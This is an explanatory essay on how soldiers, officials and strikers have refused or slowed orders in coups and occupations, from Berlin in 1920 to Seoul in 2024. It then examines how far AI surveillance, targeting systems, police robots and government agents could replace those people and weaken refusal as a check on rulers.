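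Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, on the morning a newly elected parliament was due to meet. Soldiers arrested Aung San Suu Kyi, the civilian leader, along with many members of parliament, and the army declared a state of emergency. When mass protests followed, soldiers and police killed hundreds of people within three months.

In Myanmar, many of those ordered to shoot refused. Police officers fled to India, and thousands of soldiers and police eventually deserted or joined the resistance. But they mostly left alone or in small groups, and the large combat units did not change sides. The army lost much territory to armed opponents and began conscription in 2024, yet its leaders kept power. They formally ended the emergency in July 2025, but Min Aung Hlaing, the general who had led the coup, remained in charge.

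### How often forces defect

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, is the best-known attempt to count such cases. It covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its full stated aim within about a year of its peak. Fifty-three percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones.

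Chenoweth and Stephan counted only large-scale breakdowns of obedience as defections. Campaigns that produced such defections were much more likely to succeed, but security forces defected in only about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In the other half, the government gave way while its forces were still largely obedient, although some of those governments may have feared that the obedience would not last.

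These figures do not show how much defection contributes to a campaign's success. Soldiers may abandon a government because it is already losing, in which case defection is partly a result of that success.

Most coup statistics exclude self-coups. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's *Global Instances of Coups* (2011) counts 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, with the plotters holding power for at least seven days. It defines a coup as an attempt to unseat the sitting leader, so what Fujimori and Yoon did would not count.

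John Chin and Joseph Wright, political scientists who collect data on coups, published a short analysis, *What is a self-coup?* (2024), in the week of Yoon's attempted self-coup. They counted a few dozen self-coups by elected leaders since 1945 and found that roughly four in five had succeeded. They described South Korea as a notable exception.

A success rate of four in five covers only the self-coups that presidents attempted. Presidents usually ask their generals first, or at least guess what they would say, and those who drop the idea because they expect a refusal are not counted. The rate therefore does not show that a president who ordered a self-coup without considering whether the generals would obey would have an 80 percent chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 presidents consider a self-coup, 70 drop it because they doubt the army, and 24 of the remaining 30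 succeed. The recorded success rate would be 80 percent, even though the prospect of refusal had stopped most of the 100.

### Why some forces refuse and others obey

Governments that expect trouble often choose troops with few ties to the people they will face. China's leaders used units from distant provinces against protesters in Beijing in 1989. Myanmar's soldiers and their families live largely in closed military compounds, apart from civilians. But soldiers who share a background with protesters may still shoot at them. Myanmar's army recruits mainly from the Bamar majority, and in 2021 it fired on crowds in Bamar cities.

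Pay and promotion give officers a reason to keep the ruler in power. Myanmar's army owns large business groups, and senior officers would have a lot to lose under a civilian government. In South Korea, the generals who owed their careers to the defence minister obeyed him. These rewards go mainly to people at the top, which may help explain why so many of the refusals came from colonels, majors and ordinary police officers.

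Fear of punishment can lead soldiers to obey or to refuse. Xu went to prison for disobeying, and every Chinese officer could see the risk of doing the same. In South Korea, special forces enforcing martial law killed well over a hundred people in the city of Gwangju in May 1980. In 1996 a court convicted the general behind it, Chun Doo-hwan, who had since been president. An officer in Seoul in 2024 therefore knew that obeying might lead to prison too. The special forces had obeyed in 1980 but mostly held back in 2024, so a country's army can change a great deal within one career.

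Officers also refuse more easily when they can tell that an order is unlawful. The lawyers in Seoul could cite the Martial Law Act, and the Peruvian commanders could cite an article of the constitution. The Constitutional Court later held 8–0 that Yoon had broken the constitution and the law, according to ICONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. Knowing the law gave officers a justification for refusing, but it did not make them refuse. The generals had access to the same laws, and the court that sentenced Yeo found that he knew the purpose was illegal.

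Finally, soldiers consider who will win. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the same side as other soldiers, because otherwise they would have to fight them. They therefore watch for signs of which side the others will choose. A few tanks changing sides in Moscow or a joint statement in Lima can be such a sign.

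Soldiers and police can refuse orders more easily when they have someone else to obey. Yeltsin in Moscow, the National Assembly in Seoul and Congress in Lima in 2022 could all claim lawful authority while the attempt to seize power was still going on. Fujimori surrounded Congress with tanks before it could meet, and Myanmar's generals arrested the members of parliament first. In China, the Communist Party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed martial law but had lost power before the shooting began.

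Refusal is also more likely while soldiers doubt that the new order will last. In Moscow, Seoul and Lima, the attempts collapsed within three days, when such doubt was still possible. Once it has gone, refusing means risking prison for a cause that looks lost. Marcos had ruled the Philippines for two decades when part of his army defected, but a disputed election had just made it uncertain again who would hold power.

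## How officials and workers slow or block emergency orders

Soldiers can occupy a ministry in a morning, but they still need officials and workers to run it, pay the troops, issue permits and keep the power on. Premise 2 covers these people too. Most of them can disobey more safely than a soldier can, because it is hard to tell whether an official is stalling or busy with other work.

### Ways to hold up an order

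When Jair Bolsonaro became president of Brazil in 2019, many of his new managers did not know the rules of the agencies they had taken over. Officials in the environmental agencies took advantage of this. One recalled saying, "You cannot do this; the rules do not allow you to." At first the managers were afraid to press on. For *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance*, Bersch and Lotta (2023) interviewed more than a hundred Brazilian federal officials. Some had pretended to be busy, and others had sent reports to organisations that could sue the government.

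Officials and workers can slow or block an order through friction, such as using the rules as an excuse or pretending to be busy. They can also do it by means other than friction, including open refusal, leaks, resignations and strikes. The downsides of these methods differ a great deal.

| What people do | What it costs them | What it costs the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse openly | Often their job, sometimes their freedom | The order stops until someone else takes the post |
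| Delay, or keep asking questions | Little, unless a manager notices | Time |
| Read the order narrowly | Little, while the rules support them | Part of the order's effect, until the rules change |
| Leak | Dismissal or prosecution if caught | Secrecy, and opponents get time to prepare |
| Resign | Salary and career | Expertise, but the ruler also loses an opponent |
| Strike | Pay, and in a crisis perhaps their lives | Whole services at once |

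Resignation is often the most honourable choice but the least effective. In April 2019 Brazil's environment minister, Ricardo Salles, threatened staff of the agency that manages the country's nature reserves with disciplinary proceedings for missing an event to which they had not been invited. The head of the agency resigned, followed by all the directors, and Salles replaced them with military police officers from São Paulo.

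Friction is also hard to recognise from outside. In *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Taggart and Bedwell sorted dissent in four US public lands agencies by how hard people worked and whether they meant to help or harm. A clerk who does the minimum may be resisting or may only be fed up, and both the ruler and anyone counting cases of resistance have trouble telling which.

### Berlin, March 1920

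In early 1920 Germany's elected government ordered the Ehrhardt Brigade to disband. The brigade was one of the Freikorps, volunteer military units that the government had to dissolve under the Treaty of Versailles. General Walther von Lüttwitz rejected the order, and on the night of 12 March he sent the brigade's 5,000 men into Berlin.

The first refusal of the crisis helped the people who were seizing power. The defence minister, Gustav Noske, asked the army's commanders to protect the government, and they told him their soldiers would not fire on other soldiers. President Friedrich Ebert and most of the cabinet fled, first to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. On the morning of Saturday 13 March, Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, had himself proclaimed chancellor.

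The Social Democrats in the government called for a general strike that morning, and the largest union federation backed them in the afternoon. The strike began in Berlin on Sunday and spread across the country on Monday. Twelve million people took part, according to Schneider's short history, *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (2021). Trains and trams stopped, and nobody printed newspapers, delivered the post or connected telephone calls. In Berlin the gas, water and electricity went off.

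Meanwhile, officials of the national and Prussian governments refused to work for Kapp, and the central bank, the Reichsbank, would not pay out his soldiers' wages. Several well-known conservatives turned down posts in his cabinet. Officials sided with him in significant numbers only in the eastern provinces.

Kapp offered the unions a place in his government. When their leader, Carl Legien, declined, Kapp threatened strike leaders and pickets with summary execution, and Freikorps soldiers shot at strikers in several towns. The strike continued, and Kapp gave up on Wednesday 17 March. Lüttwitz tried to carry on alone as a military dictator, but his commanders abandoned him within a day.

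German History in Documents and Images attributes the Kapp Putsch's failure to ministry officials' loyalty to the lawful government and to the strike. The effects of the two are difficult to separate because they overlapped almost completely. Officials began refusing orders at the weekend, the strike became national on Monday, and the putsch had failed by Wednesday. Some of the same people also took part in both, since railway, postal and telephone workers were public employees.

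Without the strike, Kapp might have waited for the officials to give in. Many senior officials sympathised with him and were waiting to see who would win, and he could have promoted those who came over first. Without the officials' refusal, the trains would still have stopped, but Kapp would have had money and a working government while he waited out the strike. The strike probably explains why he fell in days rather than months. His offer to Legien suggests that he, too, saw it as the more urgent problem.

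A government that automated its ministries would no longer depend on officials, but workers could still block its orders unless machines also ran the railways and power stations. Technology has already removed some of the workers' power to do this. In 1920 operators had to connect most telephone calls by hand, so they could stop most of a city's calls by staying at home. Automatic exchanges, which nobody introduced to make coups easier, later removed the need for an operator to connect each call.

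The winning side suffered too. As the Ehrhardt Brigade left Berlin on 18 March, it fired machine guns into a jeering crowd, killing 12 people and badly wounding 30. The unions stayed on strike until 23 March to demand deeper reforms, and the government broke most of the promises it made to get them back to work. In the Ruhr, armed workers fought on until the army crushed them. A court convicted just one of the putsch's leaders. Prussia did remove 88 district administrators who had been ready to follow Kapp.

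### What officials say they would do

Berlin in 1920 shows that officials can refuse orders, but it is little evidence of how many would. Researchers have tried to measure this by asking officials, mostly in Brazil, whether they would refuse.

For *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (2021), Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues surveyed Brazilian federal officials in 2017, when Michel Temer was president. Temer had taken office after his predecessor's impeachment and had an approval rating of about 3 percent. The survey went to 26,616 people, of whom 1,695 answered all the questions on sabotage and motivation. The researchers asked them to imagine that managers insisted on a policy that could seriously harm society.

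| Response to the harmful policy | Would do it often or almost always |
|---|---|
| Try to persuade managers to drop it | 64.3% |
| Privately urge colleagues not to carry it out | 38.3% |
| Quit | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately disobey | 25.1% |
| Privately undermine it within the agency | 24.4% |

Only 7.5 percent said they would rarely or never do any of these things. But these are stated intentions, and the chain model suggests they overstate actual resistance. If a quarter of officials disobeyed, each deciding independently, an order that needed five of them would succeed only 24 percent of the time. Governments with bad policies do not usually fail that often. Either many officials would behave differently when the order came, or their superiors would get it carried out without them.

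The officials most likely to resist are also the most likely to leave. Among those who would often quit over such a policy, 11 percent would engage in sabotage, compared with 3 percent of those who would stay. Schuster and colleagues conclude that principled civil servants protect the public for a while and then leave. They also found that officials who felt closely supervised were less willing to engage in sabotage but no less willing to object or resign. AI monitoring of staff might therefore suppress covert resistance first, though a correlation in one survey can't establish that.

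People may not admit to disobedience even in an anonymous survey. A *list experiment* avoids asking them directly. João Guedes-Neto and Guy Peters ran one with 146 municipal officials for *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage in Times of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), shortly before Bolsonaro took office. They asked the officials how many projects on a list, but not which ones, would make a typical official put in less effort. Half the officials saw four projects, including one that required extra training. The other half saw the same four plus one that would reduce political freedoms such as freedom of speech.

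The first group counted 1.96 projects on average and the second 2.77. The difference of 0.81 implies that about 81 percent thought an attack on political freedoms would make a typical official work less hard. The sample was small, so the estimate is rough, and the 95 percent confidence interval starts at about 46 percent. The question also concerns a typical official rather than the person answering, and working less hard is much milder than blocking an order. Guedes-Neto (2026) warns in *Experimentos de survey na administração pública brasileira*, a guide to such methods, that resistance may be rarer in practice because it has consequences for those who resist.

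In *Bureaucrats' willingness to resist democratic backsliding*, Guedes-Neto reports two list experiments with 557 Brazilian treasury lawyers. The lawyers were widely willing to neglect undemocratic work and somewhat less willing to sabotage it. In *Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding*, Guedes-Neto and Peters (2025) studied 942 officials in three countries and found that Brazilians were the most willing to resist, followed by the British and then the Americans.

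In 2023, after Bolsonaro had left office, Mariana Costa Silveira and five colleagues studied what makes Brazilian federal officials willing to resist. They used a *conjoint experiment*, which presents invented situations that differ at random in several features at once. Support from co-workers, professional associations and a trustworthy complaints office each made officials more willing to resist openly, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Officials were less willing to resist silently when their co-workers disagreed with resisting. This fits Granovetter's threshold model, in which people wait for others to act.

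The team sent 296,048 invitations, and 2,481 people completed the survey, less than 1%. Those who did may have been unusually brave or angry. This would affect any estimate of how many officials would resist more than it would affect the comparison between situations, which the survey varied at random.

### How Bolsonaro's government overcame friction

For the first few months, officials successfully resisted Bolsonaro's managers by telling them that the rules did not allow something. The government learned from this, and Salles, a lawyer, changed the rules.

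The environmental agencies made more than 600 important regulatory changes under Bolsonaro, many of which needed only the minister's signature. Inspectors had been able to fine people on their own authority for breaking environmental law, but now they needed approval from a committee of political appointees, most of them from the military. In the chain model, Salles reduced the number of posts required for his own orders and added posts for the inspectors' fines.

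Officials responded by acting together. When a manager forbade one of them to enter information in the agency's records because it would document a decision, her colleagues all entered it at the same time. The ministry then targeted individual officials. It banned staff from posting on their own social media, and disciplinary cases more than doubled between 2019 and 2021. In one office, managers took down the walls so that staff could all see one another. A tenth of the environment ministry's civil servants left in 2020 alone.

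Bersch and Lotta's interviews show how resistance failed, but they can't show how common it was, because the researchers looked for people who had resisted and let them suggest others. Satellite images suggest that Brazil lost about twice as much forest in 2022 as in an average year of the previous decade.

Dias and Schapiro (2026) argue in *Resisting democratic backsliding from within the state* that resistance worked in Brazilian environmental politics where several institutions had overlapping authority. This is compatible with its weaker results in the ministry, because Salles could rewrite his own department's rules but not those of bodies he did not control. After Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, the next government did not have to undo the measures that officials had delayed until then.

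### The occupied Netherlands

Most of these officials at least disliked what their superiors wanted. Most Dutch officials under German occupation also disliked their orders, but most of them carried them out.

When Germany invaded in May 1940, the Dutch cabinet fled to London and left the heads of the civil service in charge of the ministries. Under instructions from 1937, officials were to stay at their posts during an occupation as long as this served the population more than the enemy. The rule was reasonable, since people still needed ration cards and clean water, but it left each official to judge when staying had begun to serve the enemy more.

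In October 1940 the German occupiers of the Netherlands required civil servants to declare whether they had Jewish ancestry. Nearly all signed, and the Germans then removed the Jewish civil servants from their posts. In January 1941 the Germans ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with the local authorities. About 160,000 people did, and the Germans classed about 140,000 of them as Jews. Dutch towns already kept unusually complete population registers. Jacob Lentz, the official who supervised them, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. Amsterdam's statistical office drew a map of the city with one dot for every ten Jewish residents.

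Trains to the camps began leaving in July 1942. Dutch police helped with the arrests and Dutch railway workers drove the trains. About three-quarters of the country's Jews died, compared with roughly 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. Dutch clerks had compiled a complete list of names and addresses, which made it much easier to find people. The registers do not explain all of the difference, because the Netherlands also had few escape routes, and the SS had more influence there than in Belgium, which the German army governed. Survival also varied widely between Dutch towns that kept the same kind of register.

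Few people refused, partly because of the sequence of the tasks. A clerk who registered a family in early 1941 was filling in a routine form, eighteen months before the deportations. The list was finished before anyone could see what it was for. In the chain model, each person decides whether to refuse a known order, but here the people in several required posts had done their part before the order existed.

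Dividing the work also makes each part easier to do. Stanley Milgram tested this in experiments described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), in which volunteers were told they were giving another person electric shocks. When they had to press the switch themselves, 26 out of 40 went on to the highest voltage. When they only did a secondary task while someone else pressed it, 37 out of 40 continued to the end. Some volunteers probably guessed that the shocks were fake, which makes the exact numbers less certain. Still, when the work is divided among a registrar, a policeman and a train driver, each can believe that the real decision lies with somebody else.

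Some people in the Netherlands did resist. In February 1941 tram drivers, dockers and other workers in Amsterdam went on strike after the Germans rounded up more than 400 Jewish men. German forces broke the strike within two days and killed nine people. In March 1943 a resistance group set fire to Amsterdam's population register. The firemen delayed, then used far more water than they needed, which ruined more records. About 15 percent were lost, and the Germans executed twelve of those involved.

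Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944 at the request of their government in exile in London, which wanted to help an Allied attack. The strike showed that they could have stopped the trains deporting Jews, but the last transport had already left. The Germans retaliated by blocking food shipments to the western Netherlands for several weeks, which contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people.

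### Whether officials should obstruct

In 2018 Miles Taylor, a member of Donald Trump's administration, wrote anonymously in the *New York Times* that officials were working to thwart the president's more misguided impulses. Nobody had elected Taylor, and many voters had chosen Trump because of those impulses. Schuster and colleagues accept in principle the objection that officials who put their own values above those of elected politicians may weaken democracy while believing they are defending it.

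The objection to letting officials delay orders is stronger in a real crisis. Suppose a government lawfully orders the shutdown of a data centre because an AI system there is attacking hospitals. An official who delays the shutdown for three days by asking questions does harm that no court can repair. Habits that slow a would-be dictator also slow a competent government, which may have little time.

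Defenders reply that friction gives people with the authority to decide more time to act. In Seoul the delays let parliament vote, and the military lawyers who objected cited the law, not their own preferences. Officials serve the law and not just the person at the top, so they have no duty to obey an unlawful order.

The difficulty with this reply is that somebody has to decide which orders are unlawful. The German commanders who would not protect their government in 1920 and the eastern officials who joined Kapp's coup presumably thought they had good reasons. A rule that officials should follow their consciences would have excused both groups too.

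A better rule depends on who makes the final decision. Asking for an order in writing, or for a legal opinion, delays a lawful government by a few hours and leaves that decision to somebody else. It can do an unlawful government much more harm, which is why the Brazilian manager did not want anything on record. Secret sabotage makes the official the final judge, which is hard to defend while courts and parliaments still work. The firemen in the occupied Netherlands were right to take their time because no court could have overruled the deportations.

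### When friction is enough

Kapp needed the country to obey him within days, before the lawful government could recover, and his coup failed within a week. Bolsonaro had four years and the German occupiers had five, which was long enough to replace some people, frighten the rest and rewrite rules. Obstruction alone rarely stops a ruler who has that much time, but it can still decide the outcome if something else is coming, such as a court hearing, an election or the return of the lawful government.

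A hypothetical example shows how automation would change this. Suppose a deportation order must pass through ten officials who each take three days to process it, so the order takes thirty days. If a court will hear the case after three weeks, the hearing comes before the deportation. But if software instantly completes six of the ten steps, the order takes twelve days and the person is deported nine days before the hearing, even though the remaining four officials are no more obedient than before.

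Open refusal doesn't depend on time in the same way. The Reichsbank could block Kapp's payments outright because he had no other bank. A ruler with months to spare can end such a refusal by appointing someone more willing. A strike is harder to deal with because nobody can replace twelve million people in a week, but it needs unions or something like them, and workers the country can't do without.

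## How far AI can replace the people who enforce and administer

Kapp's coup failed partly because nobody would run the trains or pay his soldiers. Premise 4 is that AI could do that work, and the soldiers' work too. By late 2026 machines did some of this work with very few people and had barely started on the rest, so we need to test the premise separately for each job.

AI can also weaken refusal as a check on a ruler without taking over every job. A ruler might *replace* people outright. If machines do only part of the work, the ruler needs fewer people and can *select* the most loyal. If people keep their jobs, software can *monitor* them so the ruler catches resistance early. Of these three methods, monitoring needs the least advanced AI.

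| Work | In use by late 2026 | Tested, planned or just starting | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Face recognition, number-plate cameras, police drones | Robot patrols of the US border | Acting on what the machines found |
| Choosing suspects and targets | Software that flags people for police, auditors or air strikes | Tools to pick people for deportation | Approving the choice, sometimes in seconds |
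| Physical force | Robots that patrol, follow people or open doors | Armed police drones, AI fighter pilots | Arresting, searching and guarding |
| Office work | Chatbots, document review, audit selection | AI agents that handle whole cases | Most decisions, exceptions and complaints |
| Upkeep | Software that works around broken chips | Little | Power supply, repairs, making new chips |

### Surveillance

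Watching people is the easiest of these jobs to automate. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a US military programme in which 20 people using AI to analyse video do work that once took 2,000. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* that AI tools at the National Security Agency can speed up work that takes analysts days or weeks.

Hundreds of police departments in the United States also have waivers to fly surveillance drones that navigate with AI (Ludwig, 2026, *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*). Oceanside, California, added two drones to its fleet after a trial halved response times for the most urgent calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026).

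*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) is the best comparison of such systems across countries. It traces how six governments or their contractors each built and used an AI system, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The Russian system, Sfera, recognises faces in the Moscow metro. The authorities introduced it as a way to pay fares. By 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. They also arrested some earlier protesters ahead of major holidays, before anyone had planned a protest.

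Sfera could find a protester in a crowd of commuters, but a police officer still had to make the arrest. With good surveillance, a government may need fewer arrests, because people who expect the police to identify them stay at home. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) cites early evidence that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance.

### Choosing suspects and targets

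In Gaza, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to recommend suspected militants as targets. The army says that analysts checked each recommendation against international law and its own rules. Investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, long enough only to confirm that the target was male. The system misidentified about one person in ten. The army has reportedly stopped using it, but nobody has confirmed this.

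An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 in an hour. The analyst's approval is required, and they could refuse any target, but they have no time to find a reason to. In the chain model, the analyst would count as a human check with some chance of refusal. In practice that chance may be close to zero, so a government can automate a decision while a person still formally makes it.

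China's system in the Xinjiang region combines medical, electricity, phone and location data on the Uyghur minority. The software that collects the data is advanced, but Sania and colleagues report that simple rules, not machine learning, determined whom the police detained. They conclude that authoritarian uses of AI do not depend on highly capable models. Premise 4 therefore already holds for this kind of work, since a government willing to detain the wrong people could automate the choice of whom to detain years ago.

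Amsterdam's city government built a tool to detect welfare fraud, found in tests that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch, and dropped it after a series of audits. It was the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled.

Sania and colleagues show how repression can work with AI, but not how often governments that buy such systems use them that way. They studied only six systems, and Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, points to large gaps in the public information about them. Sania and colleagues also looked for features that enable repression and left the features that restrain it for later work.

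### Physical force

Machines are much worse at arresting people than at finding them. According to Tokson, some police robots in China patrol public places and scan faces. When a robot recognises a wanted person, it follows them until human officers arrive. Others can knock a suspect over or fire a net. New York's police have robot dogs with an arm that opens doors.

Killing is easier to automate than arrest. In 2016, Dallas police killed a sniper with a robot carrying explosives, the first such killing by US police (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). Officers controlled that robot. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv without infantry, using ground robots and drones that people operated remotely. The US military has gone further in tests, flying an AI-controlled F-16 in mock dogfights against human pilots.

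Armed police drones are close but not yet routine. In June, *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) warned that American lawmakers had very little time left to regulate them. In November, while governments discussed autonomous weapons at the UN, *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) said that no laws protected Americans from police who used armed drones or robots.

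US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to spend up to $2 million on remote-controlled robot dogs, according to a partisan newsletter by Lawrence (2026), *Trump Is Adding Terrifying Robotic Technology to His Arsenal Against Americans*. Lawrence mainly worries that the agency could mount guns on them. But the whole budget would buy 26 robots at the model's 2020 launch price of $74,500, and each would need an operator.

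To detain a family in a fourth-floor flat, someone has to climb the stairs, get through the door, tell the parents from the grandparents, search the rooms and bring everyone down alive. Someone must then feed and guard them for months. Buildings and people vary, and a mistake can injure the officer as well as the suspect. A drone above the street can kill the family or frighten them into coming out, but it cannot carry out the arrest or guard them afterwards.

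A ruler can also choose punishments that machines can carry out. In February 2022 Canada's government used emergency powers against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa with trucks. Banks froze more than 200 accounts without police using force, but clearing the streets still took hundreds of officers. Software could freeze accounts, cancel licences and enforce house arrest by camera long before it could run a prison. A government that relied on such penalties would need far fewer enforcers, at least against people with something to lose.

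### Office work

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 reported uses of AI at 41 US federal agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. But nearly 60 percent of the uses for which agencies gave a stage of development were still pilots or had not started. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (May 2026) that AI had yet to fundamentally transform the executive branch, and that this might be due to bureaucratic inertia as much as to any limits of the technology.

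Agencies have started to buy AI agents, which carry out a series of steps instead of just answering a question. According to FedTech (2026), an agent at the Labor Department will take down a caller's details, open a formal case, and pass it to a human worker if the caller asks. The Department of Veterans Affairs has signed a three-year, $1.6 billion agreement for agents across its operations. Most of this was still a plan in 2026, but it covers the kind of work that lets human staff create friction. An agent that opens each case immediately would remove the delay that occurs when staff leave a file at the bottom of a pile.

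Governments can use the same AI software to carry out different policies. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe a programme in Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, that rewards companies for using AI to quickly reject requests for treatment considered wasteful. They point out that the government could use the same tools to approve necessary treatment faster. They don't expect AI to govern entirely "anytime soon".

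The federal government has lost staff faster than AI could have replaced them. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reports that 22 large agencies lost nearly 256,000 employees between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 11 percent of the total. The losses followed incentives to resign, layoffs and limits on hiring. The cuts have since become a reason to automate. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department official, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the people. Rojas would let AI agents run alone only with minimal privileges and strong monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the border agency, still wanted humans in the loop.

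Automating government work in haste leads to errors. In early 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all the Department of Veterans Affairs' contracts within 30 days. A programmer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, wrote an AI tool to help. ProPublica obtained the code and showed it to experts, who found that it relied on older, general-purpose models unsuited to the task.

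A ruler might tolerate software that wrongly detains one person in ten, but not software that fails to pay one soldier in ten. The office work that keeps his own side loyal is therefore harder to hand over to AI than the work that harms his opponents.

### Keeping the machines running

Automated enforcement would depend on technicians as human enforcement depends on soldiers. The US tax agency had 126 uses of AI in 2025, from phone bots to models that choose which returns to audit. But it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI to staff cuts, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). Contractors had helped build 72 percent of the federal government's fully deployed AI uses for which Brookings found information on who built them. Since 2016, fewer than 3 percent of the federal government's technical job listings had mentioned AI skills.

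*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could undermine civilian control of the state, argues that rulers have always both needed and feared armed forces, and that AI poses a similar problem. It increases what the state can do but makes the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them.

How soon a technician's refusal would matter depends on the job. An engineer who cuts the power to a data centre stops it at once. A refusal to repair hardware would take longer to have an effect. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from faulty hardware, but software handled all but three without significant intervention by staff. Software can work around a broken chip for a while, but somebody eventually has to replace it. The supply of new chips is the slowest limit to take effect and the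 hardest for one country to escape. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. But a ruler with a large stock of chips could go without new ones for years.

Upkeep is therefore one of the hardest functions to automate, along with arrest and detention. All three require physical work in varied places, and a failure hurts the ruler directly. Upkeep has the further problem that if robots repaired the data centres, people would still have to repair the robots until robots could do that too.

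### What replacement would remove

Kulveit and colleagues explain that security forces can now overthrow a government, stand aside while someone else does, or refuse particular orders. Replacing them with AI would weaken all of these restraints on the government and give it more powerful forces. If the government can control them, the AI systems would not build independent power bases, take bribes or challenge orders out of personal conviction.

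Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to taxes. Governments that rely on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. So replacing workers in the private economy could weaken the public's influence over the state, even if every police officer were still human.

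Tokson illustrates what would be lost with an example from the night of martial law in Seoul. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. Tokson assumes that a machine would not back down, although that depends on how its makers train it (premise 5). Automation would also remove witnesses. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison because people inside the system spoke up. They think AI systems built to protect government secrets would not leak by default.

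Several pressures push governments towards replacing people with AI, even if no leader wants to get rid of people who might refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders will inevitably conclude that faster and possibly cheaper machines should replace human operators. Any country that kept human soldiers because they can refuse orders they think are wrong would worry about losing a war to a country that had replaced its soldiers.

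### Perfect enforcement

Rozenshtein's idea of *perfect enforcement* concerns a different human limit. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, far more than its officials could enforce. Prosecutors and police therefore choose their cases, and this discretion leaves room for mercy. The Supreme Court has held that judges should usually not review a decision to leave a violation alone, partly because agencies must ration their resources.

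If AI could detect every violation, officials would no longer have to choose which ones to pursue. The constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". A president could argue that this permits or even demands total enforcement, since a shortage of staff would no longer justify doing less. Rozenshtein adds that courts might find such a system fairer than the present one, because it would treat identical violations identically.

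Laws would also become harsher without any change in their wording. Suppose police detect an offence one time in a hundred, and Congress sets the fine at $1,000 on the assumption that most offenders will never pay it. An offender then pays an average of $10 per offence. With perfect detection, the offender would pay $1,000 every time under the same law.

Rozenshtein's example of visa overstays, however, has ICE officers blindly carry out millions of instructions from the system. Software can write a million arrest orders overnight, but it can't add officers to serve them. Perfect enforcement is therefore most plausible for penalties that can be imposed by changing a database entry, such as fines, cancelled visas and frozen accounts. AI would move the bottleneck in arrests from finding people to seizing them, so officers' willingness to do it would still matter.

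### The least automated post

This is a general objection to premise 4. If an order needs 20 people and machines take over 19 of the posts, the last person can still stop it by refusing. By this reasoning, if a government has automated everything except arrest, the officers who make arrests can still block its orders.

The usual reply is that a few people are easier to choose and pay than many. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 officers would obey any order. A ruler who needs 600 officers must rely on hundreds of others, but one who needs only 40 could choose them all from those 50. The budget that paid 1,000 officers could also pay each of the 40 officers 25 times the old wage. Tokson makes the same point about commanders, who would need to enlist fewer officers to control an area by force.

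But the ruler must first find the 50, and a fairly accurate test is not enough. Suppose a loyalty test is right nine times in ten, both for fanatics and for other officers. Then 45 of the 50 fanatics would pass, but so would 95 of the other 950 officers. Only about a third of the 140 who pass would obey any order, so a force of 40 chosen at random from them would contain about 13 fanatics. Watching how officers behave over several years would work better, and high pay might keep some of the non-fanatics obedient.

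Events in Seoul suggest that a leader's selection of loyal subordinates is still a serious danger, because the generals whom the defence minister had picked obeyed and most of the useful refusals came from below them. If machines had replaced those lower ranks, the order to clear parliament would have passed only through people the minister had chosen. Even partial automation can help a ruler if it removes the posts he could not fill with allies.

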